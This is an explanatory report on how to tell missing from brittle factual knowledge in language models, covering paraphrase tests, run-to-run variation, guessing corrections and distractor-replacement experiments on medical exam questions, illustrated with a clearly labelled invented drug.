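# Missing and brittle knowledge in language models: what a wrong answer shows

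## What does it mean for a language model to know a fact?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, following patterns it learned from a large body of writing. When it gives a wrong answer to a factual question, such as one about drugs or tax law, it may never have learned the fact, which is called missing knowledge. It may also have learned the fact but fail to give it when someone rewords the question or adds a paragraph of background, which is called brittle knowledge. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) compares missing knowledge to an empty shelf and brittle knowledge to a lost key, and points out that an accuracy score doesn't distinguish between them. Fixing missing knowledge takes more training data or a larger model, while fixing brittle knowledge takes work on how the model uses what it has already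 learned.

### Answering from the weights

Developers train a language model by giving it text with a word hidden and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights or parameters, so that the right word becomes slightly more probable. After training the weights stay fixed. When a question arrives, the program cuts it into tokens (words or fragments of words), runs them through many layers of arithmetic with the weights, and ends up with a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

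P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

The program does not look up a record about the subject of the question at any point in this procedure. It produces "Paris" after "The capital of France is" because the arithmetic makes that word probable. A different wording feeds different numbers into the first layer, and the arithmetic will often still lead to the same answer, though it doesn't have to. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) compares a formal database query for Barack Obama's birthplace with the prompt "Barack Obama was born in _". The database query has one correct form and returns a fixed result, whereas the prompt can be worded in many ways, none of which is guaranteed to produce the correct answer.

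A model's parametric knowledge is whatever it can answer from its weights alone, without documents or a search engine. Questions that test it are called closed-book questions. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) gave this name to the task, in which the model must "look up" information in its own parameters. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) applies the same method to law and medicine. Supporting text is left out because it can hide a gap in the model's parametric knowledge. In *NanoKnow* (2026), a study of the small nanochat models, accuracy jumped at every model size once the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

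The same study found the models more accurate on closed-book questions whose answers appear in their training data. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes a way to deliberately create gaps in a model's knowledge by training it on anonymised text. A three-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary text correctly answered 40.3% of the closed-book questions in LAMA, a collection of simple facts. Its counterpart trained on anonymised text answered 3.8%, and rewording the questions will not recover much of the missing knowledge.

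Nobody can directly inspect an ordinary language model to see which facts it holds. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Defining Knowledge* that, as far as they knew, no one had identified a component of a language model that stores knowledge as such. Researchers therefore have to rely on indirect evidence from the model's answers and its activations, the intermediate numbers its layers compute while producing an answer.

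A model's activations sometimes contain evidence of a fact that never appears in its answers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to judge whether a proposed answer was correct. They then drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three openly available models. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it in any of the 1,000 attempts and the researchers had to add it to the list by hand. A test based only on answers would have counted those facts as missing. However, recognising a supplied answer is easier than producing it, and a user gets only what the model produces. Probing also requires access to a model's internals, which the companies behind the strongest commercial models do not give. Calderon and colleagues, who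 tested several of those models, relied on answers for that reason and because researchers still dispute whether internal measures reliably detect a stored fact.

### One drug, six wordings

Beltrazine is an invented drug with exactly one contraindication (a condition that rules out its use), the eye disease glaucoma. Four imaginary models answer six closed-book questions about the drug. The questions differ in tone and grammar but have the same correct answer.

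| Wording | Missing | Brittle | Robust | Falsely learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Which condition is the contraindication to beltrazine? | asthma | glaucoma | glaucoma | gout |
| 2. Patients with which disease must never take beltrazine? | gout | glaucoma | glaucoma | gout |
| 3. Complete: "Do not prescribe beltrazine to anyone who has …" | kidney failure | glaucoma | glaucoma | gout |
| 4. I am about to prescribe beltrazine. Which diagnosis in the notes should stop me? | asthma | asthma | glaucoma | gout |
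| 5. My doctor gave me beltrazine. Which illness would mean I must not take it? | epilepsy | epilepsy | glaucoma | gout |
| 6. The beltrazine leaflet excludes people with one disease. Name it. | not sure | glaucoma | glaucoma | gout |

Knowledge is missing when no reasonable wording of the question gets the correct answer from the model more often than guessing would. The knowledge would still count as missing if "glaucoma" appeared once in the first column of answers, since many real drugs carry a glaucoma warning and a model could guess it. Knowledge is brittle when the model answers correctly more often than guessing would under some wordings, but fails under others that should make no difference. It is robust when the model answers correctly under every reasonable wording the tester tried, so the term applies only to those wordings.

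The model in the last column has learned something false, perhaps because its training text repeated an error or because a drug with a similar name does carry a warning about gout. Like the model in the missing case, it lacks the correct fact, but its error is harder to detect. A careful user who rephrases the question will get the same answer and be reassured.

A tester who used only wording 1 would give the brittle and robust models the same score, and a tester who used only wording 4 could not tell the brittle model from the one that never learned the fact.

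All four patterns appear in real data. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) lists answers from BERT-large, an early Google model that fills in blanks. The model answered Cardiff to three differently worded questions about the capital of Wales. It answered Microsoft to three about who made Yahoo! Messenger, although the product's name contains the right answer. When asked in different ways who made iCloud, it answered Microsoft, Google and Sony. It correctly said that the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw "was born in" Amsterdam, but also that he was "native to" Madagascar and a "Luxembourg-born person".

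There is no sharp line between missing and falsely learned facts. When BERT-large answered a question wrongly under every wording, two wordings still produced the same wrong answer 48.1% of the time. Agreement between answers is therefore weak evidence that they are true. The Pauw case is also open to dispute as an example of brittleness, because Amsterdam is a decent guess for anyone with a Dutch name. Jiang and colleagues also ran their tests on a harder set of facts, from which earlier researchers had removed those that could be guessed from a name, and scores dropped sharply.

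### Right once, or right every time

On a lenient standard, a language model knows a fact if it gives the correct answer once. The argument for this standard is that a correct answer must have a source. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) observes that a model naming the capital of France in free text has thousands of cities to choose from, so a correct answer is very unlikely to be an accident.

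One correct answer in several attempts is weaker evidence that a model knows a fact when there are few plausible answers. In the facts that Jiang and colleagues used, French was the correct answer to more than half of the questions about a person's native language. The problem is worse with multiple choice. A model that picks at random among four options, independently each time, has a chance of 1 − (3/4)⁶, or about 82%, of being right at least once in six attempts. Even when the one correct answer isn't a lucky guess, it shows that the fact is somewhere in the weights, which is little help to a person whose wording of the question doesn't retrieve it.

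Under a strict standard, a model knows a fact only if it answers correctly however the question is asked. This is much closer to what people mean when they say that a colleague knows the contraindications of a drug. But a single badly worded question can make a model fail, and the result depends on how many wordings the tester tries. If a model has a 95% chance of answering each wording correctly, independently of the others, it will pass a test of six wordings about 74% of the time and a test of twenty about 36% of the time.

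Even requiring a correct answer under every wording does not rule out guessing. Elazar and colleagues included a baseline that always gives the most common answer for the type of question. Its answers never contradict each other, and it was correct under every wording for 23.1% of the facts without using any information about the individual subjects.

Calderon and colleagues use both standards. They take one success in a favourable setting as proof that a fact is stored, but say that the model knows it only if it succeeds on every question. Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge as a matter of degree. They pair each correct answer with each plausible wrong one, calculate the fraction of pairs in which the model scores the correct answer higher, and average that fraction over all paraphrases of the question. For example, if the correct answer is glaucoma and the model scores it above three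 of four wrong diseases under one wording, its score for that wording is 0.75. Only a score of 1 under all wordings counts as perfect knowledge. Their experiment used only one wording per question, because scoring a thousand answers to each question already took a lot of computation.

Philosophers have long argued over the definition of knowledge, and Fierro and colleagues translated five of their accounts into conditions that a language model could meet or fail. The first defines knowledge as true belief that fits with everything else the subject believes, and the second as true belief with a justification. The third treats knowledge as basic and does not analyse it further. The fourth requires that the belief come from an intellectual virtue, such as aiming at the truth. The fifth, which is more pragmatic, requires that the belief lead to correct predictions on relevant matters.

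They tried several of these on a small model, Llama-3-8B, using the fact that platypuses are mammals. The model affirmed the fact and correctly added that platypuses have fur. But it also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which implies that platypuses are not mammals, so it fails the first account. It passes the account that requires justification, because it could explain step by step why a platypus counts as a mammal. It also passes the pragmatic account, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is nearly always right.

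The example shows that a test could be much stricter, since a model might give the same answer to every rewording of a question and still contradict it when asked about its consequences. It also shows the problem with a lenient test, which can count a lucky guess as knowledge. Several of the philosophers build their accounts to rule that out. Fierro and colleagues note that the field usually requires a correct answer to only one wording, a looser standard than the definitions it appears to rest on.

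They also surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. When asked whether language models currently know things, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes. The computer scientists split almost evenly, with 34% saying yes and 31% no. This report can leave that dispute open, because whatever people think about belief, they can test whether a model's answer about glaucoma stays the same when the question is reworded.

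### Early results on small models

The lenient practice goes back to *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), in which Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues proposed that a language model might serve as a database of facts. Such databases take great effort to build, whereas a model picks up facts from plain text. The team created LAMA, which turns each fact into a sentence with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and they counted a fact as known if the model filled the gap correctly. On 34,039 facts from Wikidata, BERT-large's first choice was correct 32.3% of the time, but always naming the most frequent answer for the type of fact would already score 22.0%. For relations with a single answer in each direction, such as capital cities, it was correct 74.5% of the time.

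Petroni and colleagues wrote one sentence pattern for each relation. They knew that other patterns could do better or worse, so they called their scores a lower bound on what the models knew. Jiang and colleagues tried to raise that bound by collecting alternative prompts from Wikipedia sentences and making more by translating prompts into German and back. With the smaller BERT-base, the best single prompts raised accuracy from 31.1% to 34.1%, and a weighted combination of prompts reached 39.6%. Counting a fact whenever any prompt succeeded raised the figure to 52.6%, though with dozens of prompts per relation, some of those successes were probably luck. Changing only "plays in" to "plays at" in a prompt about an athlete's position raised accuracy by 23.2 percentage points.

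Elazar and colleagues then measured how many facts a model gets right under every phrasing. Their experts assembled 328 phrasings for 38 relations and checked that those for each relation meant the same thing. BERT-large got 65.7% of the facts right under at least one phrasing, 48.1% under the standard phrasing and 29.5% under all of them. Of the facts it got right under the standard phrasing, it missed roughly four in ten under some other phrasing, even though its answers were limited to a list of candidates, which made the task easier.

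These results are old and come from small models, so the percentages don't measure how current products perform. BERT-large has 340 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of today's leading systems, and it fills gaps in sentences rather than holding conversations as modern models do. Newer models still have the weakness, though. *Brittlebench* (2026), which covers recent open and commercial models, reports that scores on widely used tests fall by up to about 21% when the inputs change but their meaning does not.

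### Acting on a single reply

A doctor and a patient will ask about beltrazine in different words, and probably neither will use the words of an exam. A model that answers one wording correctly may still get another wrong. Faghih and colleagues call correctness on a single prompt a poor indicator of reliability. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, measured this risk for facts and mathematics problems that a model had already answered correctly once. They tracked how far the model's internal representation of each item drifted as they changed the wording, format, context or language. They then asked about each item in a way they had held back. Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, answered correctly 83.8% of the time for items with little drift and 66.3% for items with a lot. Even with little drift, it failed about one time in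 six, and a user who sees a correct first answer cannot tell which group the item belongs to.

A model can also get a fact wrong because of what came earlier in the conversation. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) examines small models that first answered a question correctly under two wordings and then abandoned the answer under pressure in the chat. In 98 such cases with the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the model recovered the right answer 28.6% of the time when the conversation continued and 85.7% of the time in a new one, so most of those facts were still stored in its weights.

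A hospital pharmacist might test the brittle model with wording 1, get the answer "glaucoma", and recommend the model to the ward. A patient with glaucoma might then go home, type wording 5, get the answer "epilepsy", and take the drug despite not having epilepsy.

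## How can a test tell a missing fact from one the model loses?

A tester has to ask for the same fact in several ways, and see which answers are right, to tell brittle knowledge from robust knowledge. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) formalizes this using the set of all questions that ask for a fact and a probability threshold above 50%. Knowledge is robust ("prompt-agnostic") if the model gives the correct answer a probability above the threshold for every question, brittle ("prompt-sensitive") if it does so for only some, and missing ("unanswerable") if it does so for none.

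Testers can't ask every possible question, so they use a sample. They also have to make sure that a changed answer comes from the change they meant to test, not from a bad paraphrase, a random slip or a lucky guess.

### Five steps

1. Ask the original closed-book question and record the answer.
2. Write several other wordings, or have a language model write them, and throw out any that ask for something else. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, give the checking to a second model, which has to decide whether a reader who had never seen the original would arrive at the same answer. "Half an hour" can replace "30 minutes", but "72 hours" can't replace "8 days".
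3. Ask every wording several times, including the original. Keep the instructions, the answer format and the amount of thinking the same throughout. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats this as a condition for comparing wordings at all, since otherwise a flip might come from the format.
4. Grade each answer as right, wrong or declined, by the same standard for every wording. The grader has to accept "12", "twelve" and "a dozen" as one answer.
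5. Classify the fact as robust, brittle, missing or falsely learned by its pattern of answers, as in the earlier beltrazine table, allowing for lucky guesses.

Thakur and colleagues checked how many wordings a tester needs. They tested eight open models on mathematics problems and multiple-choice exam questions, using about thirteen wordings per problem. Across all the wordings, 67.2% of the problems switched between right and wrong at least once. A single random rewording revealed the switch in only 30% of those problems, while five revealed it in 74% and ten in 93%. A fact that looks robust or missing after two wordings may therefore prove brittle after ten.

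The repeats in step 3 are needed even when the temperature is zero. Temperature is a setting that controls how often the program picks a token other than the most probable one, and at zero it always picks the most probable. Even then, identical requests often produce different text. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen model at temperature zero, which produced 80 different texts about the physicist Richard Feynman. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using the service. A different batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that small difference can change which one the program picks. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) also found variation between runs on reasoning tasks when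 the program always took the most probable token.

The Feynman texts first diverged at the 103rd token, where 992 of them put the birthplace in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". Both are correct, but the same kind of variation could produce a wrong answer. Suppose a model knows a fact but still gets it wrong on 2% of requests, whatever the wording. A tester who asks six wordings once each will see at least one error for about 11% of such facts and will call them brittle. Repeating a single wording shows how many errors to expect when nothing has changed.

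### A thousand questions

Suppose a tester asks a model 1,000 open-ended questions in six wordings each, one of which is the benchmark's standard wording. The model answers 700 questions correctly in all six wordings, 230 in only some and 70 in none. In the standard wording, it answers 850 correctly. These include all 700 robust facts, so the other 150 are brittle, and the remaining 80 brittle facts are among its 150 errors.

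| | Standard wording right | Standard wording wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in all six | 700 | 0 | 700 |
| Right in some | 150 | 80 | 230 |
| Right in none | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

Rewording the question corrects 80 of the model's 150 errors, which are therefore recoverable, and breaks 150 of its 850 successes, which are therefore unreliable. Thakur and colleagues point out that the best-case and all-wordings accuracies follow exactly from the standard score. Adding the share of questions that rewording recovers gives a best-case accuracy of 93% (85 + 8), and subtracting the share that it breaks gives an all-wordings accuracy of 70% (85 − 15). *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, treats the best-case set as what the model's parameters contain and the all-wordings set as what an observer can count on seeing.

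A second model might answer 850 questions correctly in all six wordings and the other 150 in none. It would also score 85% on the benchmark, but all its errors would come from gaps in its knowledge, and none of its correct answers would depend on the wording.

### What each change can prove

Rewording is only one way to vary a question. In the table, the beltrazine question becomes multiple choice, with glaucoma, asthma, gout and epilepsy as the options.

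| Change | Example | Same question and answer? | What a lost correct answer shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Contraindication to" becomes "must never take" | Yes, if the paraphrase is good | Recall depends on the words |
| Reordered options | Glaucoma moves from A to C | Yes | The choice depended on position or letter |
| Changed distractors | Cataract replaces gout | Same answer, different comparison | The model could rule out gout but not cataract |
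| Irrelevant added text | A paragraph about hospital parking comes first | Yes | Unrelated text disturbs the answer |
| Misleading added text | "A colleague says it is only dangerous in gout" | Same fact, new false evidence | A false hint outweighed whatever the model had stored |

Rewording a question gives the most direct evidence of brittle recall. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports results for a one-billion-parameter model on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. New phrasings turned 102 wrong answers into right ones and 149 right answers into wrong ones. Accuracy fell by only 1.9 points, although 251 answers had flipped. The size of the change also matters. In experiments by Thakur and colleagues, extra whitespace made models lose 11.7% of their correct answers, while splitting a problem into a series of smaller questions made them lose 48.9%.

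Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question tests a model without changing any of the wording. Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, rotated the options so that each appeared once under each letter, and counted a flip whenever the model chose different content. A model that always answers A has therefore flipped, because A stood for a different option each time. If it chooses the same content every time, it is stable but may still be wrong. Across 41 versions of open models and 12 benchmarks, they found that flips were concentrated on questions where the model's two leading options had nearly equal probabilities. Given one question that flipped and one that didn't, the flipped one typically had the smaller gap between those probabilities 85% of the time. A narrow gap can mean weak knowledge or none at all, so reordering is better at exposing lucky correct answers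 than at proving that a model has stored a fact.

Changing a distractor also tests whether the model knows the whole fact. A model with only a vague association between beltrazine and eyes will pick glaucoma as long as it is the only eye disease on the list. If the list also includes cataract, the model may switch to that. The switch shows partial knowledge rather than a failure of recall, because the model never had the whole fact.

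A wrong answer to a prompt containing misleading text is the weakest evidence that a model lacks a fact. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) applied seven kinds of change to 100 school mathematics problems. All four models tested fell below 80% of their normal accuracy when the prompt included sufficiently forceful conflicting instructions, even though the problem was the same and the models could do much of the arithmetic. One of the seven kinds of change made the problem unanswerable, for example by removing a necessary number, so the right response was to refuse. A tester who still expected the original answer would have marked a correct refusal as a failure.

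### Thirteen models under rewording

Faghih and colleagues ran the rewording test on 13 models. Four were OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, and nine were open Llama and Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All 13 are well behind today's best models. The questions, which all required open-ended answers, came from SimpleQA (1,129 short factual questions), TruthfulQA (511 questions that invite popular misconceptions), GSM8K (989 school mathematics problems) and MATH-500 (152 harder ones).

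GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, prompted to vary the structure or tone. The team discarded any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each remaining paraphrase had the same meaning as the original, and a separate model checked that the two versions implied each other. Five people also judged about 1,250 pairs. They agreed with the automatic checks on 92.4% of the GSM8K pairs, 94.6% for MATH-500, 96.9% for SimpleQA and 98.0% for TruthfulQA. On the factual questions, four models graded the answers, and a grade counted only if at least three of them agreed.

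In these measures, N is the number of questions, and [ ] equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 when it is false. The sums run over all questions.

- Original accuracy = (1/N) × Σ [the original wording gets a correct answer]
- Best-case accuracy = (1/N) × Σ [at least one wording gets a correct answer]
- All-wordings accuracy = (1/N) × Σ [every wording gets a correct answer]
- Mismatch rate = (1/N) × Σ [the grade on the original wording differs from the most common grade across the paraphrases]
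- Right-to-wrong flip rate = P(the majority grade is not correct | the original answer was correct)
- Wrong-to-right flip rate = P(the majority grade is correct | the original answer was not correct)

Both flip rates use the majority result across paraphrases, so a correct answer that fails under one paraphrase in eight doesn't count as a flip. In the thousand-question example, by contrast, a single failure was enough to classify a correct answer as unreliable.

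Rewording the questions changed average accuracy little, usually by 0 to 5 percentage points and never by more than 7.3. The grades of individual questions were much less stable, with mismatch rates of up to 23%. Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA both on the original wording and by majority vote, yet 23.1% of the questions changed grade. The factual benchmarks have three grades (correct, incorrect and not attempted), so a change from a wrong answer to a refusal also counts as a mismatch. Based on the flip rates, the model lost correct answers on about 5.7% of all questions and gained them on another 5.7%, so only about half of the mismatches involved a correct answer.

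| Benchmark and model | Original | Best case | All wordings | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 49.2% | 25.0% | 11.3% | 7.2% |
| SimpleQA, GPT-4o | 19.8% | 31.0% | 7.6% | 31.9% | 3.6% |
| SimpleQA, Qwen-3 32B | 4.2% | 8.7% | 1.6% | 32.6% | 0.7% |
| TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 85.7% | 58.5% | 5.8% | 13.5% |
| TruthfulQA, GPT-4o | 56.6% | 72.2% | 40.2% | 11.2% | 14.0% |
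| TruthfulQA, Qwen-3 32B | 65.2% | 75.5% | 44.1% | 10.7% | 11.9% |

For GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, about a quarter of the facts were robust, about a quarter were brittle and half were missing, at least under these wordings. When the model got the original question wrong, it answered at least one paraphrase correctly only 20.4% of the time, so most of its errors on SimpleQA look like real gaps. On TruthfulQA the figure was 44.8%. Some of that difference may come from lucky guesses, since a question about a popular myth often has only two likely answers, the myth and its denial.

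When the team reworded the SimpleQA questions, GPT-4o lost almost a third of its correct answers. It also declined to answer more often (63.6% of the time, up from 55.8%), and its share of wrong answers fell. Many of the lost answers may have become refusals, which would do a user less harm than false answers.

Larger models were generally more consistent. Thinking helped on some benchmarks. For example, it raised the share of TruthfulQA questions that Qwen-3 32B answered correctly in every wording from 44.1% to 69.8%. On SimpleQA, that share fell from 1.6% to 0.8% with thinking.

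All-wordings accuracy is the least reliable of these measures, because one bad paraphrase can make a whole question count as wrong. If 7.6% of the GSM8K paraphrases were faulty and each question had eight, nearly half of the questions would have at least one faulty paraphrase. When the team required GPT-5 to approve the paraphrases as well, the mismatch rate of GPT-4.1-mini on GSM8K fell from 2.7% to 1.4%, though the rates of weaker models changed little. The paper also gives two different all-wordings figures for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, 70.0% and 87.2%. The factual benchmarks are more reliable, because the human judges agreed with the checks more often on them.

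### Ten thousand tokens of gibberish

Paraphrases are hard to check because new wording can shift the meaning slightly. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) avoided this problem by keeping the question unchanged and putting nonsense before it. They made up words from three to eight random letters, removed any that looked like ordinary English, and assembled ten texts of 10,000 tokens each. Then they tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. Each model answered every question 20 times on its own and 20 times with nonsense before it, twice for each text. They turned thinking off, or used the lowest setting if a model didn't allow that.

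For each question, they subtracted the share of correct answers without the nonsense from the share with it. The average of these differences is the change in benchmark accuracy. They used "instability" to mean the average size of the differences, ignoring sign. If one question goes from 20 correct answers out of 20 to 10, and another goes from 10 to 20, accuracy doesn't change but instability is 50 points. They also calculated the average loss among the 10% of questions where accuracy fell most.

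Two sets of 20 answers will differ by chance, and these differences don't cancel out when their signs are ignored. To estimate this noise, the team repeatedly drew both sets from the answers without nonsense, then subtracted the result from the raw instability. For GPT-5.5 on SimpleQA, the raw instability was 6.1 points, of which 3.7, more than half, were noise.

In 27 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy changed by at most 2.1 points. GPT-5.5 was the least affected overall. On SimpleQA, its accuracy fell by 0.9 points, its corrected instability was 2.4 points, and the worst-hit tenth of questions lost 11.0 points. Mistral-Large-3 lost only 1.8 points of accuracy on the same benchmark, but its corrected instability was 9.6 points and its worst-hit tenth lost 51.6. Nonsense could also raise accuracy, as it did by 8.5 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on GPQA, a set of graduate-level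 science questions.

The affected questions differed from model to model, with an average correlation of 0.00 on both SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro (a broad multiple-choice exam). A tester therefore can't assume that questions that are fragile for one model will be fragile for another. More natural text, such as random web pages or earlier questions and answers, had similar effects, and even ten tokens of nonsense had a measurable effect. When the team asked GPT-4.1 to reason step by step, its instability on SimpleQA fell from 3.1 to 1.7 points.

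The researchers had a model classify the errors behind the large changes in GPT-5.4's answers, and only some involved stored facts. On MMLU-Pro, 61.6% of the new errors were calculation mistakes. On SimpleQA, 96.0% were wrong facts, so its results bear most directly on brittle knowledge.

### Correcting for guesses

As calculated earlier, a model that guesses independently among four options has an 82% chance of being right at least once in six attempts, but its chance of being right all six times is (1/4)⁶, or about 0.02%. Guessing therefore greatly inflates best-case accuracy but barely affects all-wordings accuracy.

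A single accuracy score allows a simple correction. Suppose a model knows a share k of the facts and always answers those correctly. On the remaining share, 1 − k, it guesses and is right a quarter of the time. Its accuracy a is then

a = k + (1 − k)/4, which rearranges to k = (4a − 1)/3.

If a model guesses at random among four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, an accuracy of 85% means that it knows 80% of the facts, and an accuracy of 25% means that it knows none. If the model with 85% accuracy answers 1,000 multiple-choice questions in six wordings each, and guesses separately each time, it will get the 800 answers it knows right in every wording, so it has no brittle knowledge. But it will guess right at least once on about 164 of the other 200 questions. Those will look brittle, and only 36 will look missing. Its best-case accuracy, which counts a question as correct if the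 model gets it right in any wording, will be about 96%.

This may explain some of the results in *The Wording Effect* on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Granite-34B-Code, a programming model, scored 46.4% on the original questions, but 89.6% when a question counted as correct if the model answered it correctly under any wording. Thakur and colleagues interpret an answer recovered by rewording as a capability that the original wording hid. But a model that guessed independently thirteen times among four options would be right at least once 97.6% of the time, so the 89.6% score is poor evidence of hidden knowledge.

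A tester could use a stricter rule, calling a fact brittle only if at least four of six answers are correct and leaving facts with one to three correct answers undecided. Pure guessing gets four or more right only 3.8% of the time, but seven or eight of the 200 unknown facts would still pass.

This calculation rests on assumptions that often don't hold for real models. The formula leaves no room for brittle facts, so k is at most the share of facts that a model can produce under one particular wording. It also assumes that a guessing model considers all four options equally likely. If the model can always rule out two of them, its guesses are right half the time, and an accuracy of 85% means that it knows only 70% of the facts. Falsely learned facts make k too low, because the model gets them wrong more often than a guesser would. With enough of them, accuracy falls below 25% and k becomes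 negative.

The six-wording calculation also assumes that the guesses are independent. Ok and colleagues found that when answers changed with the order of the options, they tended towards the letters the model favoured. In the extreme case, a model knows nothing and always answers A. If the tester rotates the options of each four-option question through all four positions, this model will be right exactly once per question, so its best-case accuracy will be 100%. If the tester rewords the questions but keeps the options in the same order, the model will look robust on every question whose correct answer is A.

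## What happens to medical exam answers when one wrong option is replaced?

A model that correctly picks glaucoma over asthma, gout and epilepsy may fail when cataract replaces one of the wrong options. Xian, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Biomedical Knowledge Robustness in Large Language Models by Query-Efficient Sampling Attacks*, tested this kind of change on thousands of medical exam questions. They replaced the name of one drug or disease in a wrong option and kept the patient's description, the question and the correct answer the same. A single replacement usually reduced a model's number of correct answers by 10% to 20%. They concluded that the results "highlight the brittleness of domain knowledge".

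The percentages are out of date. An earlier version of the paper, *Zero-shot sampling of adversarial entities in biomedical question answering* (Xian, Lee and colleagues, 2024), covers Google's Flan-T5 family, Flan-UL2 and PaLM 2, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and two models with extra medical training, MedAlpaca-7B and Palmyra-Med-20B. The best of them correctly answered about two thirds of the questions in its strongest subject. The conclusion about brittleness is worth checking because people still draw it from similar tests.

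Xian and colleagues call the replacement an adversarial distractor if the model answers the original question correctly and the changed question incorrectly. The incorrect answer doesn't have to be the new name. The new name must be the same type as the old one, so a drug replaces a drug and a disease replaces a disease. The definition limits how many characters may change, but not how much the option's meaning may change.

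### Choosing the new name

The researchers needed a way to pick one name out of thousands. They used an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a word or phrase, from a language model trained on biomedical text. Names with related meanings tend to have similar lists. The distance h between two names is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their lists, so it is close to 0 for names that the embedding treats as nearly the same. If k is the correct answer and e is a candidate name, the chance of picking e is

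P(e) = h(k, e)ⁿ / Σ h(k, e′)ⁿ,

where the sum runs over every candidate e′. The tester sets the exponent n. In this illustration, the correct answer is glaucoma, there are only three candidates, and the distances are invented.

| Candidate | Distance from glaucoma | n = −2 | n = 0 | n = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-angle glaucoma | 0.1 | 92.8% | 33.3% | 1.2% |
| Asthma | 0.4 | 5.8% | 33.3% | 19.8% |
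| A chromosome deletion syndrome | 0.8 | 1.4% | 33.3% | 79.0% |

A negative n makes names close to the correct answer more likely to be picked, and a positive n makes distant names more likely. At n = 0, every name has the same chance. As n goes to infinity, the chance of picking the most distant name approaches 1, and as n goes to negative infinity, the same is true of the nearest name.

Xian and colleagues tried values of n from −50 to 50. Such large exponents make sense when the list contains thousands of names at very similar distances. With n = 2, a name at distance 0.80 is only about 3% more likely to be chosen than one at 0.79, but with n = 50 it is almost twice as likely.

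The drug list had about 2,300 names of medicines approved in the United States, and the disease list had about 9,800 names from a research database. More than 9,300 questions came from MedQA-USMLE, which has long case descriptions like those American medical students face. More than 3,800 came from MedMCQA, which has short questions from Indian medical exams. Software labelled the drugs and diseases in the wrong options and sorted the questions by those labels.

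Each model first answered the original question at temperature zero, with no worked examples in the prompt. If it was right, the researchers replaced the drug or disease in the wrong options that was closest to the correct answer, then asked again. Replacing it with a random or distant name usually removed the most closely related wrong option, which should make the question easier for a person who knows the subject.

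### One attempt and eight

This table shows selected results for a single replacement. "Near" refers to the negative value of n that reduced each model's performance the most, and "distant" refers to the positive value that did so.

| Questions and model | Accuracy before | Correct answers lost: random name | Near name | Distant name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA drugs, Flan-T5-xl | 31.8% | 10.4% | 13.5% | 10.7% |
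| MedQA drugs, MedAlpaca-7B | 46.0% | 6.3% | 8.5% | 9.6% |
| MedQA diseases, GPT-3.5 | 45.3% | 8.6% | 11.5% | 8.8% |
| MedMCQA diseases, Flan-T5-xl | 26.1% | 23.8% | 25.7% | 31.8% |
| MedMCQA diseases, Palmyra-Med-20B | 66.1% | 13.2% | 23.6% | 17.1% |

The losses are percentages of the questions that the model answered correctly before the replacement. With near names, GPT-3.5 lost 11.5% of its correct answers, so its accuracy on all questions fell by 5.2 percentage points, from 45.3% to 40.1%.

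Even those 5.2 points overstate how much the score would fall on an exam with new wrong options. The researchers replaced names only in questions that the model had answered correctly, so the score could only fall. On a full exam, some wrong answers would become right, for example when the replacement removes the option that had misled the model.

Most of the drop in accuracy also didn't depend on choosing the replacement name carefully. For GPT-3.5, a random disease lowered accuracy three quarters as much as a near one. The real gap may be smaller, because random sampling has only one setting, while the figures for near and distant names are the worst results from a range of exponents. Picking the worst of several noisy results exaggerates the harm.

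In the published version, the attacker could try up to eight names per question and needed only one of them to work. The highest success rate was 61.7%, for a model that had answered 26.1% of the questions correctly before any replacement. That rate must again be a share of the correct answers, because it is larger than the share of all questions the model got right. Out of every 100 questions, about 16 correct answers became wrong and about 10 stayed correct.

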